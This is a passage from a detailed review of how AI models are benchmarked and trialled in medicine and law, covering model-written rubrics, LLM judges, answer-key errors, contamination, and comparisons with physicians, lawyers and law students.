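Expert rubrics are expensive, so several teams have tried using models to write them. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) used 20 of Harvey's tasks, mostly reviews of deal documents. They developed their method on 16 tasks and tested it on the other four, without showing the model the experts' rubrics.

The model went through contract clauses one at a time, followed names from one document to another, and checked whether the stated facts should appear in the final work. If a text mentioned seven retention awards but a schedule listed six, for example, the model could propose a criterion about the discrepancy.

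The full pool of proposed criteria covered 87.6% of those in the experts' rubrics, but it was too large to use as a rubric. When the system selected the 60 criteria it ranked highest, coverage fell to 34.9%. Selecting 60 with knowledge of the experts' rubric kept coverage at 87.6%. The model had therefore proposed most of the experts' criteria but ranked many of them too low to be selected. Its ranking favoured points that came up repeatedly in the pool, so it could miss an important risk that appeared only once.

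The evidence is thin, with only four test tasks. The same model wrote the criteria and decided whether they matched the experts', and no person checked its decisions. If the finding holds, it would make sense for a model to propose criteria and an expert to select from them and add what is missing. This could also suit builders of social policy benchmarks, who can rarely afford rubrics written from scratch.

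### Errors that a judge cannot see

Karkehabadi and colleagues point out that a judge cannot apply a criterion that the rubric doesn't contain. Even rubrics written by experts have this problem, because experts know what a good answer should include but cannot predict every mistake. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal software and has its own benchmark, gives the example of an answer that cites a real authority for a point the authority doesn't support. An experienced lawyer would probably notice the error, but a judge with a list of required points might not.

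Benchmark builders have added separate checks for some of these errors. Artificial Analysis introduced its hallucination check after Harvey's studies found that invented facts strongly influenced which work legal professionals preferred. In Legal Research Bench, 4.3% of the agents' answers met every criterion but failed the source check.

A judge can also miss things because of how it receives the work. When Vals AI first ran Harvey's benchmark, the software removed tracked changes from Word files, so the judges could not see which text an agent had inserted or deleted in a contract. The fault affected the criteria for marked-up documents, and Vals AI later fixed it.

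*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in investment banking. Converting a spreadsheet to plain text, for example, can remove its formulas, so a judge cannot check whether a total updates correctly. The researchers built a judge that opens the original files and chooses what to inspect. With a cheap model, it detected unmet criteria about as well as the best existing system (an F1 of 0.864 against 0.852) at a fifth of the cost.

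The bankers who graded the same work agreed on 92.1% of 2,464 criteria, considerably more than the attorneys or physicians in the studies above. Many of the banking criteria concern a figure, a label or a required section, which leaves less room for opinion than judging whether a reply handles uncertainty well.

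## Coverage, leaked questions and mistakes in the tests

Even a perfect grader cannot make up for badly chosen tasks or a wrong answer key. Before relying on a score, a hospital or law firm needs to know what work the tasks cover, which country's rules they follow, whether models had already seen them, and whether anyone has checked the answers.

### Choosing what to cover

Many benchmark builders start with whatever material is easiest to get, a practice called convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues had 29 expert reviewers read the papers behind 445 benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, reports that they found 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

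In medicine, exam questions are the easy material. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in JAMA, which found that 64% of evaluations of language models in health care gave priority to licensing exams and diagnosis, and only 5% used real patient records.

MedHELM instead starts from the work done in medicine. With a clinician's help, the team organized the tasks in the JAMA review into a list of 98, with 21 subcategories and five categories. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties checked the list. They put 96.7% of the subcategories in the category the team intended, rated the list's completeness at 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments. The final list has 121 tasks in 22 subcategories.

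This check makes it less likely that the list omits a major kind of work. But the survey did not measure how often each task comes up or how much harm a mistake would do.

The team then looked for at least one benchmark for every subcategory. It found 19 existing ones, turned five datasets into benchmarks and built 13 new ones, 12 of them from patient records. It tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on all 37.

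| Category | Example of a task | Benchmarks | Range of the models' average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | Draft replies to patients' messages | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | Write a progress note after a visit | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | Analyse data from a trial | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | List possible diagnoses | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
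| Administration and workflow | Assign billing codes | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

The models seem to write notes well and do administrative work badly, but part of the gap may come from the scoring. In all six note-writing benchmarks, three LLM judges scored the notes on a five-point scale, so a decent but incomplete note still got most of the points. Most of the administrative benchmarks required an exact match with the right answer.

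Scores also vary widely within a category, which the averages don't show. In administration, the models scored between 0.78 and 0.91 on a benchmark about clinic referrals but only 0.19 to 0.35 on billing codes. A clinic that ruled out these models for all office work based on the category average would have missed a task they did well. The evidence for individual subcategories is even weaker, because 15 of the 22 have only one benchmark, so one unusual dataset can determine the result.

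Coverage also affects the overall ranking. MedHELM ranks models by how often they beat one another across all 37 benchmarks, so decision support accounts for about a third of the result and administration for about a seventh. A hospital that mainly wants help with billing would learn more from the separate scores for administrative tasks.

The nearest legal equivalent is the framework in *LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which has seven dimensions, eleven tasks and twenty abilities. It includes ethical judgement and the social effects of law, which most legal benchmarks leave out. But the team derived it from theories of education and legal interpretation, not from a survey of what lawyers do. All 8,385 questions concern Chinese law and are multiple-choice, so even the questions on judicial practice cannot test whether a model could run a hearing.

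Harvey's 24 practice areas are closer to real work, but they describe the work of large firms. Anyone building a legal version of MedHELM would also have to consult lawyers in legal aid offices and public agencies, who may mostly handle evictions and benefit appeals rather than takeovers.

### Results that hold in one country

*ClinConsensus* has 2,500 cases that physicians in China wrote or adapted from real patients, with 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. Its builders wanted to give no credit to answers that collect a few scattered points, so they needed a minimum. They asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians mark the answers. The average answer met 10.19 criteria, so the builders set the threshold at ten:

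**score for one answer = (criteria met − 9) ÷ 21, or 0 if the answer meets fewer than ten**

An answer that meets 10 criteria scores 5%, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. GPT-5.2, the best of eleven models, met 52.1% of the criteria on average but scored 32.9% by this formula.

The builders acknowledge that the threshold is not a safety standard. The median physician's answer met nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' answers would score zero. Either the physicians left out a lot that mattered, or the rubrics require more than a doctor would normally write. The scores are also low because the builders dropped any case on which three leading models had earned more than half the points.

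Medical benchmark results may not carry over to other health systems, languages or guidelines. This matters even more in law. In *LexRubric*, which tests models on Chinese legal questions, GPT-5.2 scored 56.4% and came 14th of 18 models, behind every other general-purpose model. The Chinese model Kimi K2.6 came first with 75.2%.

GPT-5.2 led on the Chinese medical benchmark but did poorly on the Chinese legal one, so language alone is unlikely to explain the poor result. A more likely reason is that law differs more between countries than medicine does. GPT-5.2 earned 63.9% of the points for legal reasoning but only 37.8% for legal accuracy, while LegalOne-8B, a far smaller model built for Chinese law, earned 61.7% for accuracy. The comparison between the two benchmarks is rough because they tested different groups of models and used different judges.

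Legal benchmarks also differ in the form of answer they expect. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 596 German exam cases and 531 short questions. German examiners expect the writer to name the rule at issue, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and only then conclude. These steps account for 90 of the 100 points in *BenGER*'s rubric. Harvey's Crestview memo, by contrast, must open with a summary of the risks, so a model that follows one convention may lose marks under the other.

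BenGER scores answers out of 100 points and converts the scores to the scale of the German state examination, which runs from 0 to 18. The pass mark is 4, which corresponds to 50 of the 100 points. About 30% of candidates fail the first state exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 61.8 points on the 581 cases from a law journal and passed 83% of them. On the 15 new cases, people working without AI, most of them law students, passed 52% of the time.

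Even within Germany, a mark depends heavily on who gives it. Nagl and colleagues cite a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 exams. The highest and lowest marks for one answer were 6.47 points apart on average, enough to separate a fail from a comfortable pass. Nagl and colleagues say their scores should not be transferred to other jurisdictions. The same caution would apply between US states with different benefit rules.

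### When the rules change

An answer key that is correct when it is published can also be wrong a year later. One LexRubric question asks who gets paid first from the sale of a car that its owner has mortgaged to one creditor, pledged to another and left with a repairer whose bill is unpaid. Three criteria reward citing particular articles of China's Civil Code, and others reward concluding that the repairer comes first.

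If the legislature renumbered those articles, the three citation criteria would give points for outdated references, but the rest of the rubric would still be correct. If it changed the order of payment, most of the rubric would be wrong. A model that knew the new law would then score worse than one that did not, and because newer models are more likely to have learned it, scores could fall as models improve. Medical answer keys also become outdated when a new guideline changes a recommended dose or when treatment should start.

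Builders can put a date in the question, as Vals AI does in Legal Research Bench, but the score then becomes a weaker measure of whether a model knows the current law as time passes. They can instead review the answer key regularly, which is easier if they record the rule each criterion depends on. Many benefit rates change every year, so a benchmark for benefits advice would need a review at least once a year.

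### Leaked questions

Outsiders rarely know what is in a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs that it includes the benchmark's questions. *From Small to Large* describes one method, which gives a model only the answer options and asks it to write the question. Qwen 3.7 Plus wrote a matching question for 26.8% of 2,576 medical exam questions, and the weakest of the twelve models did so for 9.3%.

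A match doesn't prove that the model had seen the question, because a model may be able to infer the question from four unusual diagnoses. The models' accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher, on average, on the questions they could reconstruct. Some of that gap probably exists because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct.

Even if memory explained the whole gap, it would add only about two points to the overall score of a model that can reconstruct a quarter of the questions. The true effect could be larger, since a model may remember an answer without being able to reproduce the question. Still, each model failed to reconstruct most of the questions it answered correctly, so contamination is unlikely to explain most of the high scores on these exams.

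BenGER's journal cases are also public, and models may have trained on them. The 15 new cases and the short questions were unpublished when the models took the test, and they produced a similar ranking. Nagl and colleagues point out that this could mean either that there was little contamination or that contamination helped all the models about equally.

New questions help only temporarily, because later models may train on them. A held-out test set stays useful for longer. MedHELM keeps 14 of its 37 benchmarks private to protect patients and to keep the benchmarks' contents out of training data. Outside researchers can submit a model for the MedHELM team to run on the private benchmarks. The team can also check whether a model does worse on these than on comparable public ones.

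Outsiders cannot inspect private tasks for mistakes. Harvey removed 17 unsolvable criteria from its private legal tasks, and Vals AI reports that Harvey also replaced a source document that did not match its task. Users could not see these faults and had to wait for Harvey or its partners to notice them. Vals AI also fixed faults in Harvey's harness, including one that could keep finished documents from reaching the judges. It then reran every model and warned that the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

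ClinConsensus is only partly public. Anyone can download the 900 easiest cases and their rubrics, but not the reference answers. Researchers can request the full set for non-commercial use. Outsiders can therefore see what the criteria look like, but the public cases overstate how well models perform, since average scores were 28.5% on the easy cases and 18.0% on the hardest.

### Mistakes in medical answer keys

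Public tasks can be audited, and some audits have found serious errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) examined MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark in MedHELM in which models calculate medical scores, such as stroke risk, from a patient's notes. The benchmark's builders had GPT-4 extract the facts from each note and used code to calculate the reference answer.

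Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test answers without seeing the original. They accepted a new answer only if at least four copies agreed, or if three agreed and another came close. By this method, at least 27% of the original answers were probably wrong or belonged to questions with no valid answer.

In one of the faulty questions, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin and recorded a physically impossible value. In another, the code counted part of a coma score twice. A third required a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

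Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the most disputed cases themselves. Their answers agreed with the new key in 37 cases and with the original key in 10. These were the cases where the two keys differed most, so the result does not mean that 80% of the original key is wrong. The new key isn't fully reliable either, since it disagreed with the physicians in about a quarter of these cases. Only one physician reviewed each case.

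Four leading models tested in February 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% with the original answer key, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher with the corrected one. The errors in the key also affect MedHELM's finding that models are weak at calculation, but they can't explain all of it. The best MedHELM score on MedCalc-Bench was 0.35. Even if that model had lost a point for every error in the key, its corrected score would be only about 0.62.

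Errors in an answer key do further damage when developers use the key for training. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on the original answers and one on the new ones. On the 50 cases with physicians' answers, the copy trained on the original answers averaged 38.4% late in training, and the copy trained on the new answers averaged 51.9%.

Answer keys written by people can also be doubtful. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a check of 319 MedQA questions, most of which GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Two clinicians answered the questions using online sources, spending a median of 29 minutes on each. One agreed with the key on 50.7% of the questions and the other on 58.8%, and neither chose the key's answer on 97 of them.

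Either the clinicians or the answer key may have been wrong. Some disagreements may also reflect differences between British training and the American practice that MedQA assumes. Because the questions were unusually hard for GPT-4, the result does not give an error rate for MedQA as a whole. But it suggests that the last few points a model loses on the exam may not all be due to its own mistakes.

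Such audits mainly require experts' time, so it makes sense to find the suspect answers automatically first. *From Small to Large* picked out, from the 107 questions that all twelve models got wrong, those where at least eight models had chosen the same answer. Models can share a mistake, so a person still has to decide which answer is right, but has far fewer questions to check.

Ye and colleagues also recommend keeping the questions that have no valid answer and changing the answer key to "not available". A model would then get credit for recognising that the notes are insufficient. This would suit benefits work particularly well, because a claimant's file may lack a payslip or the age of someone in the household, and a key that requires an exact amount would then reward a model for guessing.

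## Comparisons with professionals and trials in practice

A correct answer key makes a model's score more accurate, but the score still does not show how a hospital's own doctors would have done on the same test, or whether they would do better work with the model's help. In both medicine and law, researchers have tested professionals on the same tasks as models and run trials in which doctors, law students or members of the public used a model. Models often beat professionals on written tasks, but the gains from using a model in trials have been smaller and less consistent.

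### Physicians on HealthBench

OpenAI had physicians write replies to HealthBench conversations, some from scratch and some from a model's draft. The Decoder reported that physicians could improve on drafts from September 2024 models, and that physicians who worked unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited replies from o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians' replies.

Physicians' scores when editing drafts are more informative than their scores when writing unaided. A physician who starts from a draft already has a reply of the right kind and length, so a higher score has to come from corrections or additions. Unaided physicians score low partly because of the format. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. Many of HealthBench's criteria also reward completeness, but a doctor who expects to see the patient again has little reason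 to put everything in one message.

On HealthBench Professional, specialist physicians matched to the tasks and given unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8, and Grok 4.20 scored 36.1.

These conditions rule out haste and a lack of sources as explanations for the specialists' score, but the specialists may have had a different idea of what an answer should contain. Physicians wrote the rubrics, but one physician's list of necessary points can differ a lot from another's, as the physicians' low scores on ClinConsensus also suggest. The fairest reading is that GPT-5.4's answers contain more of what other physicians ask for than a specialist's own answer does. This doesn't mean that the specialist would treat the patient worse.

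But the large share of hard cases probably put the models at a disadvantage, so GPT-5.4's lead over the specialists might be larger on ordinary questions.

Doctors also tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in their everyday work before its launch. According to OpenAI, they rated 99.6% of the replies in 6,924 conversations safe and accurate. This is compatible with the product's benchmark score of 59.0, because a safe and accurate reply can still omit much of what a rubric lists.

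### Young doctors in Kenya

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 cases from a larger set written by Kenyan nurses. The doctors, most of whom had less than a year's experience, answered by hand as if advising a nurse and typically spent 10 to 15 minutes on each case. The models were instructed to answer as a professor of primary health care in Kenya. Six experienced family physicians then rated the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, without knowing who or what had written them.

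| Quality (5 is best) | Doctors | Range of the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with medical guidelines | 2.86 | 4.25–4.72 |
| No omission of critical information | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| No unnecessary content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |
| No demographic bias | 4.86 | 4.91–4.94 |

Neither the doctors nor the models saw the rating scheme. But a model writes long, orderly answers by default, which suits a scheme that rates omissions and structure, while a doctor writing by hand for a colleague will leave out whatever seems obvious. That could explain much of the gap in omissions, but the gap in harm is harder to attribute to style. Before drawing their sample, Mwaniki and colleagues removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors from the full collection, which should have raised the doctors'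 ratings.

Newly qualified doctors are a realistic standard for many Kenyan clinics, where they often supervise nurses. But they are a much lower standard than the specialists in HealthBench Professional, so "better than clinicians" means something different in the two studies.

### Lawyers in Vals AI's two reports

In February 2025, Vals AI compared four legal AI products with lawyers on seven kinds of task. The lawyers came from an outside legal services company and received the work as if from an ordinary client, unaware that it was for a benchmark. They had two weeks, and some of the documents were hundreds of pages long. An LLM judge checked each answer against elements that law firms had listed in advance.

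| Task | Lawyers | Best AI product |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Summarising a document | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing a transcript | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Extracting data | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Writing a chronology | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey Assistant) |
| Marking up a contract | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey Assistant) |
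| Research in US company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The lawyers did not know they were being tested, which is a strength because they had no reason to work differently from usual. However, they also could not tailor their answers to the grader. Summarizing requires choosing what to leave out, so their score of 50.3% may mean that they chose badly or only that they chose differently from the law firms.

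Vals AI's October 2025 *VLAIR* report covers legal research. ChatGPT, three specialised products and lawyers from a US firm answered the same 200 questions. The lawyers could use any tools except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians marked the answers blind. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

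Two published questions show how the lawyers gained and lost points. One asked whether the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, has jurisdiction over non-profit organisations. The lawyers relied on the statute's definition and one ruling without explaining the exceptions, and scored 18%. The AI products scored between 80% and 100%. The other question asked whether a Californian law lets someone cancel a deal if a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised these as terms from the securities business and scored 100%. Some products answered as if the question were about real estate, and their scores ranged from 3% to 80%.

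The AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 percentage points. Where the lawyers scored higher, their average lead was nine points. But the lawyers received fewer zeros. Vals AI attributes this to their shorter answers, which were often correct but left out parts of the reference answer. A client who can ask a follow-up question is better off with an incomplete answer than a wrong one, so the average probably understates the lawyers' usefulness.

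The reports also don't cover the whole market. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and LexisNexis withdrew from the February report after it was written. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out that none of the market leaders took part in the October report. Because a vendor with poor results has more reason to withdraw, the published scores may overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group.

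### GDPval's comparison without a rubric

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compared models with professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work, and a typical task takes about seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professionals' work with the models' without being told which was which.

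In the public set of 220 tasks, the experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's work 47.6% of the time. Results varied widely between occupations, so the overall figure can't be applied to lawyers or nurses specifically. In the government sector, the strongest models nearly matched professionals.

GDPval is fairer to professionals than a benchmark that scores them on a rubric they have never seen, because its graders can reward brevity. The results still depend on the graders' taste. Two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, and models lost some tasks over formatting. When other experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they called about 3% of the failures catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. In 23% of the ratings, they judged the model's work to be better after all.

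The instructions also made the tasks easier than much professional work, because they specified where to find data and how to approach the problem. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse. It had trouble working out the missing context, something junior lawyers and new caseworkers also have to work out.

Patwardhan and colleagues used the results to estimate how much time an expert could save by trying a model once and redoing the task if the result was not good enough:

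**expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time without a model**

Experts needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won outright 39% of the time, which gives:

**4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes**

GPT-5 is about 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it shortens the expert's working time by only 11%. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of comparisons, the expert would have needed about 15% longer than without a model. If a later model won 80% of comparisons, the expert would need 194 minutes by the same formula and would spend more than half of them reviewing.

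This is a calculation rather than the result of a trial. It is too pessimistic in assuming that the expert starts again whenever a draft loses, since many drafts need only small repairs. But it is also too optimistic, because it leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the expert misses.

### Members of the public with medical questions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations that might arise at home. Participants had to name conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would, mostly web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses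 across ten scenarios.

Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers also gave the models the full descriptions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one when talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
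| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

With each of the three models, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high in the control group. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, a rate not significantly different from the control group's.

The table shows that much of the benefit was lost during the conversations. On average, models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when tested alone, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the participant's first message left out important information in 16 of them. Only seven of those 16 participants added more symptoms later.

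Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Participants listed fewer conditions, but only 38.7% of those were correct, so they evidently could not tell which suggestions to trust.

Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One received advice from the model to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

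Exam scores did not predict these problems. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on them but its users scored below 20%. Tests with language models simulating patients did not predict the problems either. The simulated patients got better results than real people, and the two sets of results were only weakly correlated. Benchmarks such as AgentClinic and J1-EVAL, which also rely on simulated patients or clients, may also overstate how well models would work with real people.

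The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. HealthBench tests part of that ability with conversations in which information is missing, but a rubric for a model's reply can't measure whether a worried person answers the question or follows the advice. The participants were also reading about an imaginary illness, and people with real symptoms might describe them more fully. People seeking benefits advice could also leave out relevant details, since a claimant may not know that a lodger or a change in working hours affects the answer.

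### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

Professionals should be better at describing a case and judging a suggestion. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested this with a tool called AI Consult. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship.

AI Consult works inside the clinic's record system. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, GPT-4o reviews the record so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes the decision. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button, which they did in about 60% of visits.

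*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had an AI decision support tool with visits to clinicians who did not. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. Independent physicians reviewed the records for errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
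|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half, which left a lot of room for improvement. Clinicians seemed to learn from the warnings, as the share of visits that began with a red signal fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool.

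The reviewers only saw what clinicians had written down. Because AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in the record, some of the avoided errors may have been incomplete notes rather than mistakes in care. This is most likely for history-taking errors, which fell the most. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

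Korom and colleagues include staff of Penda and OpenAI, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. They disclosed that when GPT-4.1 reviewed the visits instead of physicians, the tool's apparent benefit was larger, with 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors. This matters for benchmarks because a study that relied only on an LLM judge would have overstated the effect.

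*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, stricter trial in the same network. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Their main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Measure | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
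|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) | 0.77 (0.30–1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |

An odds ratio below 1 means the event was less likely with the tool. For treatment failure, the raw percentages and the odds ratio point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups had a different mix of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The odds ratio is adjusted for such differences. The effect was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

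The tool clearly improved what clinicians wrote, but any effect on patients was too small for the trial to detect, partly because few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would have required more than 100,000 patients.

Another reason may be that clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel judged the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Bean and colleagues had found something similar among the public, whose final answers often left out a correct suggestion.

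Some of the results for specific conditions also showed no improvement. The tool did not change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, and clinicians who had the tool identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. Agweyu and colleagues tested many such measures without correcting for the number of tests, so the diabetes result may be due to chance. The tool cost about four cents per patient and did not lengthen the typical 11-minute consultation, so even a small benefit could be worth paying for.

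Several of the same researchers also worked on the comparison with Kenyan doctors, in which models were rated far higher on almost every quality. A hospital that saw only those ratings might have expected patients to benefit greatly. The two studies involved different models and clinicians, but the contrast suggests that a lead on written cases is a poor guide to how much patients will benefit.

### Wrong answers from legal research tools

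In 2023, several companies advertised their legal research tools as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The tools retrieve documents from a legal database and base their answers on them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of answers from the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools.

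Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated in 17% of its answers, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024). Westlaw's tool was accurate 42% of the time and hallucinated 33% of the time, partly because it wrote longer answers. Both did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, so retrieval helped, but far less than advertised.

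These figures are for 2024 products, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in applying them to current versions. It also describes an April 2026 case, *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The case shows that errors still reach the courts, but one brief can't show how common they are. Vals AI's October 2025 report mentions more than 370 known cases worldwide of court papers with invented citations or faulty analysis from AI. Calculating a rate from that count would require knowing how many court papers lawyers prepared with AI.

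The October report has no newer results for the products in the Stanford study because it did not test them. A law firm choosing a tool today would therefore have to test it on the firm's own questions.

### Law students with AI tools

A research tool's error does harm only if the lawyer fails to catch it, which is one reason to test people and tools together. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of this kind, with law students and GPT-4. The students worked much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their legal analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

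In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues ran a similar study with newer tools. The 127 students completed six assignments using Vincent AI (a legal product that uses retrieval), OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, or no AI. LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the working paper's results in detail.

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
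|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality on four of the six assignments | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Reduction in time on five of the six assignments | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Hallucinations in all the submitted work | 3 | 11 |

The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five assignments. A 37% cut in time would by itself raise output per hour by only 59%, so the productivity measure must also include the improvement in quality.

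Much of that improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism. o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three assignments, but evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. A client might value a clearer letter, but these gains don't show that a firm using the tools would make fewer mistakes.

Few hallucinations got into the students' work. If the assignments were split evenly, each tool was used for about 250 of them. The 11 hallucinations with one tool are then roughly one for every 23 assignments, and the three with the other are one for every 85. Both rates are far below the 17% to 33% in the Stanford study. The questions and tools were different, so the gap doesn't prove that students caught most of the errors, but it shows why a tool's error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate in finished work.

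Neither tool improved the quality of work on the trial's one contract task, drafting a non-disclosure agreement. Vals AI's February report had a similar result for marking up contracts, where lawyers scored 79.7% and Vincent AI scored 53.6%. Here, at least, a benchmark and a trial showed the same weakness in tools of the same period, though with so few contract tasks this could be a coincidence.

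Another trial at the University of Minnesota tested how students perform after the AI is taken away. About 100 students first summarised an unfamiliar area of property law from five sources, half of them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those with Gemini produced work that was 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and finished faster. All the students then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and those who had used Gemini earlier again did better than the rest.

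Minnesota Law suggests that early use of AI strengthened the students' independent reasoning. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* reports that students could consult their own summaries during the second task, so a simpler explanation is that those who had used Gemini had better summaries to work from. A closed-book quiz between the two tasks is better evidence about the students' understanding, and it showed no sign that using Gemini had reduced it.

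Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. A firm that looked only at the average effect would miss this difference, which matters for deciding who should use Gemini and for what.

### Why medicine has the stronger evidence

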